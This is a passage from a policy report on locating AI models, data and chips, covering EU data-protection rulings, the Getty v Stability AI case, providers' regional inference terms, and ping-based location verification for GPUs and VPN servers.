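In *Opinion 28/2024*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considered when a model trained on personal data is anonymous, at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Five months earlier, Hamburg's regulator had argued that large language models do not store personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and turns them into numerical relationships.

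The Board did not accept that as a general rule. It said regulators must decide case by case, and that a model counts as anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

1. Someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model itself.
2. Someone could obtain such data by asking the model questions, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to provide information about particular people, or to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous under this test.

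A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with evidence. Regulators can ask what it did to keep personal data out of the training set, how it limited memorisation during training, and how well the finished model withstood attempts to extract data. If the documents do not show that the measures worked, a regulator may conclude that the developer failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

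Two versions of the same model may have different legal status. A developer could retrain a model until it no longer repeats a person's medical history, and the new weights might then be free to leave Europe while the old ones were not. New extraction methods could also turn a model that seemed anonymous into one that isn't. A border check based on file type would miss these differences, since both versions are the same kind of numbers.

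This is still a weak basis for a rule on where frontier models are kept. The opinion addresses anonymity and lawful training, and does not set rules for exporting weights. Even when weights do contain personal data, the GDPR lets a company send them abroad with adequate safeguards. The GDPR protects the people whose personal data the weights contain, so it would not cover a model with dangerous abilities but no personal data.

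### Getty Images and the place of training

A copyright case in London depended partly on where a model had been trained. In 2023, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. It said Stability had used millions of its pictures for training without permission. British copyright law applies to copying in the United Kingdom, so Getty had to show that at least part of the training or development had taken place there.

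Stability tried to have that part of the case thrown out before trial. Its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, stated that the training had taken place on Amazon's cloud computers in the United States. In December 2023 the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that this evidence strongly supported Stability, but she let the claim continue. Other evidence, including some of Mostaque's public remarks, raised questions about work by staff in Britain, and Stability had not yet had to hand over its internal documents.

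Getty dropped its claim about training near the end of the trial in June 2025, acknowledging that there was no evidence that anyone had trained or developed Stable Diffusion in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about the images the model produced, after Stability blocked the prompts used to produce them.

The simplest explanation is that Mostaque's statement was true. But the case also shows why it matters who has to prove location. Getty had to prove that something had happened in Britain, and most of the relevant records belonged to Stability or its cloud supplier. In India, Mastercard had to prove what it had done with its data, and it lost access to new customers when it could not. A law on the place of training would be much easier to enforce if developers had to keep records from the start and produce them on request, because finished weights don't reliably show where they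 were trained.

Getty kept a separate claim that did not depend on where training had happened. British law also forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a protected work, and Getty argued that the model itself was one. If so, Getty needed to show only that Stability had brought the weights into the country by making them available for download there.

In her November 2025 ruling in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" in the relevant law can be an electronic copy, including one stored in the cloud. That part of the ruling means a file of weights can count as an import. But she decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights do not store Getty's pictures and never have. She did not consider it enough that exposure to the pictures during training had changed the weights. Getty won only a limited part of its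 trade mark claim, over images in which early versions of the model had reproduced its watermarks.

A week later, in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights organisation, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they had memorised and could reproduce. The two rulings differ but do not necessarily conflict, because the models and the evidence were different. Together they suggest that a court may treat some weights as copies of particular works and others as only the result of learning from those works.

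Smith gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". If a higher court accepted Getty's argument, a developer could train a model lawfully abroad and still infringe copyright by bringing the weights into Britain. That would give developers a reason to keep some models out of the country and copyright owners a reason to find out where the copies are.

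## Regional inference as AI companies sell it

Customers who need a model to run in a particular country mostly rely on contracts, because few laws address this directly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell some form of regional inference, in which the company promises to run the model on a customer's prompts only in a chosen area. The area may be one city or half a continent, and the promise often excludes part of the processing.

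### One request to ChatGPT

Suppose the hospital in Lyon subscribes to ChatGPT Enterprise and has chosen European data residency, which governs where OpenAI stores content, and European inference residency, which governs where the model runs. A doctor uploads a patient's file as a PDF and asks for a summary. Under OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, as it stood in August 2026, only some of the steps in handling this request have to take place in Europe.

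| Step | Must it happen in Europe? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI checks the doctor's login and routes the request | No |
| Software extracts the text from the PDF | No |
| A safety filter checks the request | Not specified |
| The model writes the summary on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models | Yes |
| OpenAI saves the conversation, the file and their backups | Yes |
| OpenAI records logins and usage statistics | No |
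| Staff review flagged content or answer a support request | Not specified |

The inference promise covers only work done on GPUs. Text extraction is probably the most serious gap for the hospital, since the whole patient file could leave Europe before the model in Europe processes it. OpenAI commits to deleting data it temporarily holds elsewhere, but in the TikTok case Ireland's regulator treated even brief remote access as a transfer.

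Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) get more protection at the gateway. In its terms of late November 2026, OpenAI promises that requests sent to its European or US address will stay encrypted until they reach the chosen region. The company classes support requests as "system data", which it may store anywhere. By definition, system data excludes customers' content, but TikTok's helpdesk was also meant to hold only summaries of technical problems.

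Outside services create another gap. Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization* warns that a connected service such as Slack or Google Drive may process data outside the United States even when the model runs inside the country.

### What the five companies offer

- Anthropic, late November 2026: the United States only. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a setting called inference_geo, which a customer can attach to each request with the value "us" or "global". An administrator can block every value except "us". Claude 4.5 models and older ones reject the setting.
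- OpenAI's API, late November 2026: the United States, Europe or the United Arab Emirates. The UAE had only three models, all older than the GPT-6 series. When that option opened in August it had just one, GPT-5.2, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*.
- Google, late October 2026: the United States, the EU or, for some models, a single country. Google Cloud ties the promise to the web address that the customer's software calls. Its global addresses carry no guarantee.
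- Amazon, June to August 2026: one Region, which is Amazon's term for a cluster of data centres, or a group of Regions such as those in the EU. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* explains that with a group, Amazon moves requests between its members according to demand.
- Microsoft, June 2026: one region, or a "data zone" covering the United States or the EU, according to Microsoft's *Deployment types*. Some models lack some of these options.

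Regional inference usually costs about 10% more. Anthropic charges 10% more for US-only requests, and OpenAI adds the same for eligible models released since 5 March 2026, although ChatGPT Enterprise customers pay nothing extra. Amazon charges its standard price to keep requests within a geography and gives a discount for letting them go anywhere, according to AWS's *Unlocking AI flexibility in Europe* (2026). In December 2024, Directions on Microsoft (2024) reported that a Microsoft data zone cost 10% extra. Reserved capacity in a single region cost twice as much per hour as global reserved capacity. Google has its own regional prices for the Claude models it manages.

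All five companies make separate promises about storage and processing, and a customer can easily mistake one for the other. OpenAI stores API customers' content in ten regions but guarantees local processing in only three. A company in Tokyo can therefore have its files stored in Japan and its prompts processed in another country. Anthropic's customers can currently choose only the United States for storage, and they cannot change a workspace's storage location after creating it.

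A local address can be misleading too. In *Vertex AI in the Tokyo Region*, Hamamoto (2026) found that seven of Google's models answered at its Tokyo address in September 2026, which did not match a separate list of eight models that Google promised to process in Japan. To avoid this problem, a customer described in *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) required that Claude be run in London, "not merely called from London". The team helping the customer first tried a newer interface to Claude on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, but ran into a limitation and went back to an older one.

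A provider can also change the boundaries after the customer has signed. In May 2026, Microsoft's EU zone covered regions in nine countries, including Norway and Switzerland, which are not EU members, and Microsoft reserved the right to add more without notice. By September, its terms, as quoted by the Japanese firm TIMEWELL, included a new Asia Pacific zone and allowed requests for a single region to move between regions in the same geography. Amazon fixes the list of Regions in each group and creates a new identifier when it adds a Region, so a customer must deliberately choose the larger area. A regulator would find Amazon's approach easier to supervise.

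### Exceptions for safety monitoring

AI companies monitor prompts for signs of misuse, such as attempts to build weapons, and sometimes keep copies for staff to examine. These copies can end up outside the region the customer chose.

Amazon's terms for Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, changed twice in a few months. In June 2026, customers using it on Bedrock had to let Amazon send all their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them (InfoQ, *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, 2026). By early November, Amazon kept the copies instead, and its staff could review flagged ones (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*). Some large customers were exempt until the end of the year. Later that month, AWS extended the review requirement to Fable 5.2 (AWS, *Data retention*).

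Amazon stores these copies in the Region where the model ran. A French customer that lets Amazon route requests across the EU could therefore have a month of prompts stored in another member state. In a blog post for Swiss and Austrian customers, AWS says prompts exist "in memory only" in the destination Region, but that description does not fit the Fable models.

Claude on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, had a larger gap. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that customers there could not confine Claude to Europe in July 2026. The service had an address in Sweden, but inference could happen anywhere, and Anthropic could receive flagged content even when Microsoft hosted the model. An adviser to a large Dutch bank wrote on Reddit that the bank had refused to use it for this reason. Anthropic's terms of late November still mentioned only a US zone for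 Claude on Foundry.

If OpenAI's software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, the company keeps the image for manual review, even if the customer has a "zero data retention" agreement. OpenAI also reserves the right to keep and review flagged content when investigating severe risks.

A government concerned about dangerous uses of AI would probably want much of this monitoring to continue. Its location rule would then have to cover the stored copies and the reviewers as well as the chips.

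### What the feasibility taxonomy found

In the September 2026 taxonomy of ways to govern inference, Ansari calls regional limits "jurisdiction-bounded inference". Ansari gives them the highest readiness rating, "currently deployable", because the technology is already in commercial use, but that does not mean a regulator could rely on it.

Ansari used the companies' own documentation, as saved on 22 May 2026, and examined Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in detail and Amazon more briefly. Ansari left out Microsoft because its service was largely a repackaged version of OpenAI's. That omission matters here because Microsoft defines its own data zones and also hosts Claude. A second person re-rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and disagreed on two, neither of which concerned location.

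The taxonomy shows that companies sell regional inference, but it cannot show how often requests end up in the wrong place, because Ansari did not send requests to any of these services and trace where they went.

The readiness rating assumes a cooperative deployer, meaning a company that follows its stated procedures and keeps honest records. Ansari then considered twelve combinations of an adversary's role and resources. Regional limits were adequate in two, partly effective in two and inadequate in two, and did not apply to the other six. They were adequate against a poorly resourced company that runs the model, but inadequate against a state that runs it on its own machines.

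According to Ansari, the regional records that providers give customers show where the provider admitted and routed a request, not which hardware processed it.

### What evidence the customer receives

With each answer, Anthropic returns a field naming the area where inference ran, such as "us". Customers can use it to catch their own mistakes, such as software that doesn't request US processing. But Anthropic's systems write the field, so it adds little evidence that Anthropic's routing is correct.

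Amazon's logs are more specific. Classmethod's *[アップデート] Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases がクロスリージョン推論をサポートしました*, a Japanese technical blog post, shows a log entry called inferenceRegion, which gives the Region that processed a request. Rulehound, a collection of rules for security software, includes one that flags large requests to Claude when this entry differs from the Region where the request began. A company could use that rule to catch employees getting around its policy. The rule works only if Amazon records the right Region.

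An OpenAI customer may get less information about where a request ran. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *Data Residency & Latency Effect?*, one user replied that they knew of no way to tell which region had handled a request unless the customer had specified it in advance.

The other evidence is documentary. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Asia* offers a data processing contract and cites SOC 2 Type 2, an audit in which an outside accountant tests a company's controls over several months. Such an audit, however thorough, examines only the controls the company put in scope. A customer would need to read the report to find out whether the auditor tested regional routing, including what happens when a data centre fails.

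Remote attestation by the hardware would depend less on the company's word. According to Ansari, none of the four providers in the taxonomy offered it in May 2026 through the interface that customers use to run these models, though Google and Amazon sold the underlying technology for other computing.

The five companies' residency terms also give an outsider no way to test the claim. Timing an answer does not locate the chip that produced it, because a nearby gateway may pass the request to a distant data centre. An Amazon customer can block a Region in its own account and check that requests routed there fail, but Amazon's own software enforces the block. The failure tests that Kakkad and colleagues want would be tougher, but only the provider, or an inspector it lets in, could run them on a commercial service.

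### Where the weights are

These promises concern customers' data. OpenAI expressly limits its API commitment to customer content, which excludes the weights of its own models. Google promises to keep weights in a chosen location only if they are custom weights that a customer stores on its platform. The Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft terms described here contain no commitment about where the developer's weights are stored.

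A customer can still infer a presence claim about the weights. Amazon's example for Claude Sonnet 4.5 names three US Regions that may receive a request, and each must hold the weights when it runs the model. The presence claim is useful to a regulator compiling a list of sites to inspect.

A customer who pays for US-only inference gets an assurance that its prompts will be processed only in the United States, but this doesn't cover the model's weights. Anthropic sells the same models with global routing by default, so they may be running in several other countries at the same time. A government that wanted the same assurance about the weights would have to forbid the developer from serving the model from other countries, which would cost far more than a 10% surcharge on some requests.

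### When a contract is enough

Providers can reasonably argue that ordinary customers don't need stronger proof. Amazon points to encryption in transit, logs kept in the customer's own Region and its compliance with a European code of conduct for cloud companies. If the 10% surcharge roughly reflects the cost of regional service, a provider would save little by cheating, and it could lose all its bank and hospital customers if an employee exposed it. A contract and an audit report also help a hospital meet its obligation to show its regulator that it chose its supplier carefully.

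This protection depends on the wording of the promise. If OpenAI's software extracts the text of a patient's file outside Europe, the hospital has no claim, because OpenAI never promised to do that step in Europe. The complaints about Claude on Foundry likewise concerned an option that Microsoft and Anthropic did not sell, rather than a promise they had broken.

Liability also works only if someone discovers the breach. A request sent to the wrong country during an outage would produce the same answer as one handled in the right country, and the only trace might be in the provider's records. A provider that checked for its own errors less carefully than TikTok did could repeat them for years without paying anything.

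For military secrets or the weights of a dangerous model, compensation, which cloud contracts usually cap, would not undo the harm. A contract is weakest when the provider is the party under suspicion, as it might be in an agreement between rival states, or when the provider's government can order it to break the contract and keep that secret.

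## Measuring location by signal delay

A customer or regulator that doubts an operator's records can check part of a location claim from outside by timing how long a machine takes to reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a machine that replies very quickly must be nearby. Researchers have used this method to find out where VPN servers really are, and others have proposed it for tracking AI chips.

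### From a reply to a distance

The test has four steps:

1. A landmark (a server at a known position) sends the machine a challenge, a short message that nobody could have predicted.
2. The machine replies at once.
3. The landmark records the round-trip time.
4. The tester halves that time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal.

The result is the greatest distance at which the machine could be:

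maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, but about 200 km in the glass fibre that carries most internet traffic. At fibre speed, each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 100 km to the maximum distance between the two computers.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds between a landmark and a rented machine containing a B200, a recent Nvidia AI chip. Half of that is 0.395 milliseconds, in which a signal travelling 200 km per millisecond covers 79 km, so the machine was within 79 km of the landmark. It could have been much closer, since a winding cable or a busy router may have added to the delay.

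The signal delay to one landmark places the machine within a circle on the map. With several landmarks, the machine has to be where all the circles overlap. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three landmarks. If a machine is within 500 km of Bourges in France, 500 km of Cromer in England and 800 km of Randers in Denmark, it is roughly in Belgium.

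Landmarks close to the machine help most. When Weinberg and his colleagues timed test computers against 250 landmarks around the world, they could have discarded most of the measurements without changing the result, because the circles marking where each computer could be were too large to rule anything out.

### Turning real delays into distances

Signals usually take longer than the formula assumes, because cables don't run in straight lines and internet companies pass traffic to each other wherever they have an agreement. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), a report for the US think tank IAPS, describes a message from Moscow to New York that might go through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km. Brass and Aarne also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as one between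 Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times further away.

Testers deal with this partly by calibration. They know where every landmark is, so they can time signals between landmarks and work out how fast the signals travel. For one landmark in the VPN study, the calibrated top speed was 93.5 km per millisecond, less than half the speed of light in fibre. At that speed, a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the machine is within about 470 km of the landmark, compared with 1,000 km at the full fibre speed.

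Repeating the measurement also helps, because congestion can lengthen a trip but can't shorten it below the time the signal needs. Testers therefore keep the fastest of several replies. A technical outline that builds on Brass and Aarne's report and has the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 measurements in a row. Testers would then repeat the whole test over hours or days and flag a chip only if the readings stay suspicious.

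The tester still has to choose a speed for the formula:

- A calibrated speed gives the smallest circles. But if the network near a landmark was congested during calibration, the circle may be too small and leave out the machine's true location.
- Fibre speed is a safe limit for ordinary internet traffic.
- Vacuum speed is the only one that nobody can beat. It makes each circle's radius 50% larger and its area more than twice as large, so more honest machines will seem as if they might be in a forbidden country.

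Weinberg and his colleagues tested four ways of drawing the map on 190 computers whose owners had reported the machines' locations. The simplest method, which used only maximum distances, produced an area that included the true location for 90% of the computers. They then improved this method, partly by checking the calibrated circles against larger ones based on the speed of signals in fibre, and the new version included every true location. The three more elaborate methods each missed about half of the computers or more. These methods treated a slow reply as a sign that the machine was far away, when often the network was just slow.

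### Why Singapore and Johor are hard to tell apart

The Malaysian state of Johor is across a narrow strait from Singapore, and both have many data centres. Whether a server is in Singapore or Johor can matter to investigators. In a fraud case reported in GPS Daily's *Singapore probes final destination of possible Nvidia chip servers*, Singapore's law minister said that servers containing the chips had entered Singapore and then gone to Malaysia.

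Suppose a landmark in central Singapore is 20 km from the nearest point in Johor. To show that a chip is not in Johor, the landmark must receive its reply within 0.2 milliseconds at fibre speed, or 0.13 at vacuum speed. The chip also needs time to sign its reply so that the landmark can tell who sent it. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a LessWrong forum post, estimates that signing probably takes less than a millisecond. If it took 0.3 milliseconds, the delay would be equivalent to an extra 30 km at fibre speed, and even a chip in the same room as the landmark would fail the test.

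The post gives a similar example for Seoul, which is 38 km from North Korea. To rule out North Korea, a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 0.38 milliseconds at fibre speed. Two of Microsoft's cloud regions in South Korea took 10 milliseconds to exchange messages, long enough for a signal to travel to China or Japan.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says chips can be located to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Almost all of Singapore is within that distance of Johor, Malaysia.

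More landmarks near the border would help, particularly if some were inside the data centres. A reply within 0.1 milliseconds would show that a machine was within 10 km of its landmark. But someone would have to install and guard a landmark at every site, so the test would lose much of its advantage over an inspection. The outline suggests adding authenticated satellite positioning for such sites, which would require owners to install antennas.

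Measurement error matters less where borders are far away. A distance estimate from a landmark in central France can be off by 200 km and still show that a machine is in the EU, which is all that many regional inference contracts promise. A contract that names a single small country is much harder to check.

### Checking where VPN servers are

A VPN service sends a customer's internet traffic through a server in another country, so the customer appears to be there. Companies compete on how many countries they offer, but they provide no proof of where their servers are. Zachary Weinberg, then a graduate student, became suspicious when he visited gambling sites through a server supposedly in Saudi Arabia and did not see the usual warning page. The server was in Germany, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

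He and his colleagues tested 2,269 servers that seven companies said were in 222 countries and territories. They first timed each server against three landmarks on every continent, then against another 25 on the continent where it appeared to be. About 90% of the servers ignored ordinary timing messages, so the researchers sent traffic through them from Frankfurt and subtracted the time for the leg between Frankfurt and the server.

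| Result | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Credible: the whole possible area was in the advertised country | 989 | 44% |
| Uncertain: the area covered the advertised country and others | 642 | 28% |
| False: no part of the area was in the advertised country | 638 | 28% |

For 401 of the 638 false claims, the server was on a different continent from the advertised country. The researchers used network records and lists of known data centres to resolve 353 cases that timing alone could not. In one case, the area where the server could have been covered parts of Chile and Argentina, but the only data centres in that area were in Chile.

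This is strong evidence that timing can catch a false presence claim without the operator's help. A few researchers using public landmarks measured over two thousand machines, while the European regulators in the TikTok, Meta and Uber cases apparently measured none. The results had little effect, though. The researchers sent them to the seven companies and asked for an explanation, and all seven declined to respond.

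The share of false claims doesn't apply to VPN companies in general, because five of the seven were among the 20 that advertised the most countries. The false claims were also mostly about places where few companies have servers. The ten countries with the most advertised servers accounted for 84% of the credible claims but 11% of the false ones. An AI company has less reason to lie about running a model in Frankfurt, where computing is easy to rent, than about running one in a country with few suitable data centres.

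The choice of speed affected another check on VPN servers. *ICLab* (2019), a project that monitors internet censorship, assumed that signals could not travel faster than 153 km per millisecond over long distances. With that limit, it confirmed servers in only 55 of 216 advertised countries. Its team accepted that some of the rejected servers might have been where the companies said, but preferred losing a good server to blaming the wrong country for censorship. A regulator deciding whether to fine someone would have to treat wrongly rejecting a true location as the worse error.

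*Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), a study of how VPNs affect research on websites, checked 221 VPN addresses against a commercial location database and rejected 24 that didn't match the advertised country. It then measured the signal delay to the other 197 from a landmark in the same city, and another 24 failed. The database alone would have missed this second group. In the 2018 study, too, five popular databases agreed with the VPN companies' claims more often than the measurements did.

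VPN companies had little reason at the time to interfere with signal-delay tests, but Weinberg and his colleagues warned that the companies might start if the tests became common. A smuggler or a government hiding a cluster of chips would have a reason to interfere from the beginning.

### AI chips in Japan and China

Brass and Aarne wanted to help enforce US export controls by checking that AI chips were not in a restricted country such as China. Under their scheme, now usually called ping-based location verification, each chip sends signed replies to a network of landmarks. Their example uses a landmark in Osaka and two chips that a Japanese company has bought.

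The first chip is in Tokyo. A signal takes 4.665 milliseconds to travel one way between the chip and Osaka, so the chip is within 933 km of Osaka and can't be in China. The second chip is in Shanghai, where a buyer has taken it illegally. Its signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, which puts it within 4,848 km of Osaka. It could be in China, Japan or many other countries, so an investigator has a reason to ask about it.

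Both calculations use fibre speed. At vacuum speed, the honest chip in Tokyo could be up to 1,400 km from Osaka. That range includes part of China, so the chip would fail too. After some trials with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought honest chips might fail this strict test in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would probably solve the problem for this chip, which is why the cost depends so much on the number of landmarks.

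In 2024, Brass and Aarne expected that several dozen landmarks at most would cover the world, and that the whole system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Later estimates are higher. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost of new chip firmware at under $1 million and the cost of the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The landmark range matches the figures in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which gives 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The system would still cost little compared with the chips it tracks, and probably less than sending inspectors to every site.

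Developers have demonstrated a simple version of this method on Nvidia's H100 chips, using landmarks on servers rented from Google. The demonstration shows that an H100 can give a signed, timed reply, but not how often chips in ordinary data centres would fail the check even though they are where their operators say they are.

False alarms would be a practical problem for BIS, which has few staff. If 1% of 100,000 honest chips looked suspicious in a given week, officials would have 1,000 cases to review. Repeating the test would remove many of the cases caused by brief congestion. But all the chips in a data centre share its internet connection, so a building with slow links might fail every time, even if its owner is honest. An inspector would then have to visit once and record how long a normal reply from that building takes.

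### Three tests on rented GPUs

Someone who rents a chip could also run the test. Alpay and Alpay rented five GPUs as ordinary customers, with no access to the provider's records or the chips' secret keys. They used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small devices for measuring the internet, and published location results for three machines, comparing each result with the data centre the provider had named.

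| Test | Landmarks with a usable reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, in Sofia | 30 | Somewhere within 3,168 km of the best landmark |
| V100, an older Nvidia chip | 167 | Within 270 km of the named site |
| B200 | 168 | Within 44 km of the named site |

In the first attempt, Alpay and Alpay tried 48 landmarks and measured times for 30. When they checked the circles against wrong locations, the circles ruled out nine cities, including New York, Mumbai and Tokyo, but allowed Reykjavik, on the other side of Europe. The matter was settled by network records showing that the machine's address belonged to a Bulgarian telecoms company, not by signal delay.

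For the other two machines, landmarks around the world timed a connection to each machine instead. This worked much better because some landmarks happened to be nearby. The landmark closest to the B200 gave the 79 km circle, and the one closest to the V100 gave a circle of 298 km. Both tests ruled out all eleven wrong sites.

Originally, 169 landmarks timed the B200. One recorded a time under a millisecond, which was physically impossible because its registered position was too far away. Alpay and Alpay concluded that the registered position was wrong and left the landmark out. The error was easy to spot among so many correct measurements, but with only three landmarks, one wrong position could have ruined the result.

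The measurements are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation without relying on the provider or on Alpay and Alpay. They are better evidence than the region field in a cloud company's log. However, the sample was only three machines, and their hosts weren't trying to hide anything. The wrong cities in the first attempt were mostly on other continents, so ruling them out is weak evidence that the method could distinguish Sofia from a town about 50 km away, across the Serbian border.

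### What a slow reply can and can't prove

An operator can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than physics allows, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the machine is near the landmark. A slow reply is weak evidence because the machine may be far away, the network may be congested, or someone may have added the delay.

The test is therefore much better at showing that a chip is near Tokyo than at showing directly that it isn't in China. But proof that a chip is near Tokyo can also establish that it isn't in China, since a chip can't be in two places at once. A rule should put the burden of proof on the owner, as India's did on card companies, by requiring evidence that each chip is near an approved landmark. Officials shouldn't have to prove that a chip is in a forbidden country.

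This protection depends on the speed used in the formula. Calibrated speeds are based on typical congestion, so a machine with an unusually good connection will look closer than it is. Using the speed of light in fibre also assumes that the signal travels through fibre, and light travels faster through air or space than through glass. A regulator that expects honest mistakes can use a calibrated speed, but one that suspects a government of deception would need a speed closer to that of light in a vacuum, and more landmarks to limit false alarms.

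Brass and Aarne thought even an imperfect system would deter companies that were afraid of being caught. They did not think it would reliably locate chips held by a determined state. Scher and Thiergart, who were considering treaties between rival states, also called the method relatively imprecise.

A chip also has to be switched on and connected for its location to be measured. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers often divert them. A chip's owner may have to open a firewall to let the landmark's messages in. If a chip stops replying, it may have broken down, or its owner may have sold it or moved it somewhere forbidden. A regulator would need a rule on how soon the owner must explain why it stopped.

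### Tying the reply to a chip

The formula gives the maximum distance to whatever sent the reply, which may not be the machine the tester is asking about. If a landmark in Frankfurt gets a reply in 0.5 milliseconds, a computer within 50 km sent it, but the tester needs further evidence to know which one.

A reply shows that a particular chip is at a location only if the chip signs it with a secret key that no other machine has. The challenge must be new each time so that nobody can reuse an old signature. The signature also has to be part of the timed reply, because a signature that arrives a second later could have come from the other side of the world.

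Measuring a GPU's location by signal delay is harder than it sounds because most GPUs can't exchange messages over the internet by themselves. *Location Verification for AI Chips* outlines a setup in which an ordinary processor in the same server does this for them. The processor should only pass on messages that the GPU has signed, and nobody should be able to copy the GPU's key to the processor. A regulator would also need a register that matches each key to a chip and its owner.

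Remote attestation already provides signatures that identify a chip. But *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a different kind of location check, notes that Nvidia's version of attestation does not show where the chip is. Verifying a chip's location therefore requires both attestation to identify the chip and the timing test to show where it is.

Someone could extract the key, so some researchers, including Tee and Happel in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, want to recognise each GPU by small physical differences. Alpay and Alpay also record a fingerprint, based on how long different parts of the chip take to read its memory. They store it with the network timings so that nobody can later change one without the other. In their B200 test, however, the landmarks timed a connection to the host computer, while the fingerprint came from a separate program on the GPU. The two results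 were consistent, but they didn't prove that the GPU was in the machine that replied.

### Why answer times do not locate inference

A customer can't locate a model by timing its answer to a prompt, because the customer can't tell how much of the wait was computing and how much was travel. If the model computes for 20 milliseconds, all 20 have to be counted as possible travel time. That allows 10 milliseconds each way, and at 200 km per millisecond, the computing time alone adds 2,000 km to the distance at which the model could be.

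The test becomes useless when answers are slower. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, and a signal in fibre could travel that far and back in 200 milliseconds. If an answer takes that long to begin, which is not unusual for a large model, it could have come from anywhere. The later words don't help either, because they arrive at the speed the model produces them, whatever the distance.

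Subtracting the computing time would require an exact figure, because an error of one millisecond would shift the result by 100 km. That time depends on the length of the prompt, the type of chip and how many other people are using the chip. The provider could supply a figure, but the customer would then be trusting the provider again.

The customer could instead time a simple connection to the service. This involves almost no computing, so it gives a much smaller circle. But timing a reply can at best locate the server that sent it, which here is the service's gateway rather than the chips. If the gateway is in Paris, the hospital in Lyon will get a quick reply even if the chips are in Virginia.

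To locate the inference itself, the provider would have to supply two further pieces of evidence:

- a quick signed reply from the chip to a nearby landmark, separate from any work on the prompt;
- a signed statement that the same chip ran the named model on the customer's request.

A large model runs on many chips, so the customer would need a location measurement for each of them, or proof that they were all in one building. Chips working together on one model have to exchange data very quickly, so they are kept close together, which could help show that they share a building.

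Companies that sell regional inference could provide the timing part without new hardware if their chips can already sign replies. They would, however, have to let an outside landmark contact machines they normally keep off the internet. They might reasonably refuse to do that for every customer and let an auditor run the test instead.

Even with all this evidence, timing could support only the claim that a chip or, with some changes, a stored file is in a particular place. It could not rule out a second copy of the prompt or the weights in another country, because that copy would not slow the answer down.

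## Nvidia's tracking tool and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that reports where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make such checks a legal condition of exporting advanced AI chips.

Nvidia's tracking tool and the Chip Security Act are both responses to smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is uncertain because investigators know only about the schemes they have uncovered. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at each sale.

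### What the software reports

Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the health of large groups of GPUs. A data centre operator installs a small program, or agent, on each server. The agent sends readings on power, temperature, memory and errors to Nvidia's cloud service, along with an inventory of the hardware. It cannot change the GPUs' settings, and Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

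To confirm that a GPU is genuine, the tool uses remote attestation, which Nvidia describes as follows:

1. The agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, signed with a certificate stored on the GPU.
2. It sends them to Nvidia's attestation service.
3. That service compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs daily or on demand, but only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor H100s, from the older Hopper generation, but cannot run this check on them. This is a serious gap for enforcement because vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling H100s in 2025, according to Transformer.

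### How it establishes location

Nvidia explains much less about how the tool works out where a chip is. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* shows that customers assigned these zones themselves in an early version. Now the operator gives the zone to the agent when enrolling the machine, according to *Inventory*, a later page of the guide. Both methods rely on the operator to report the zone truthfully.

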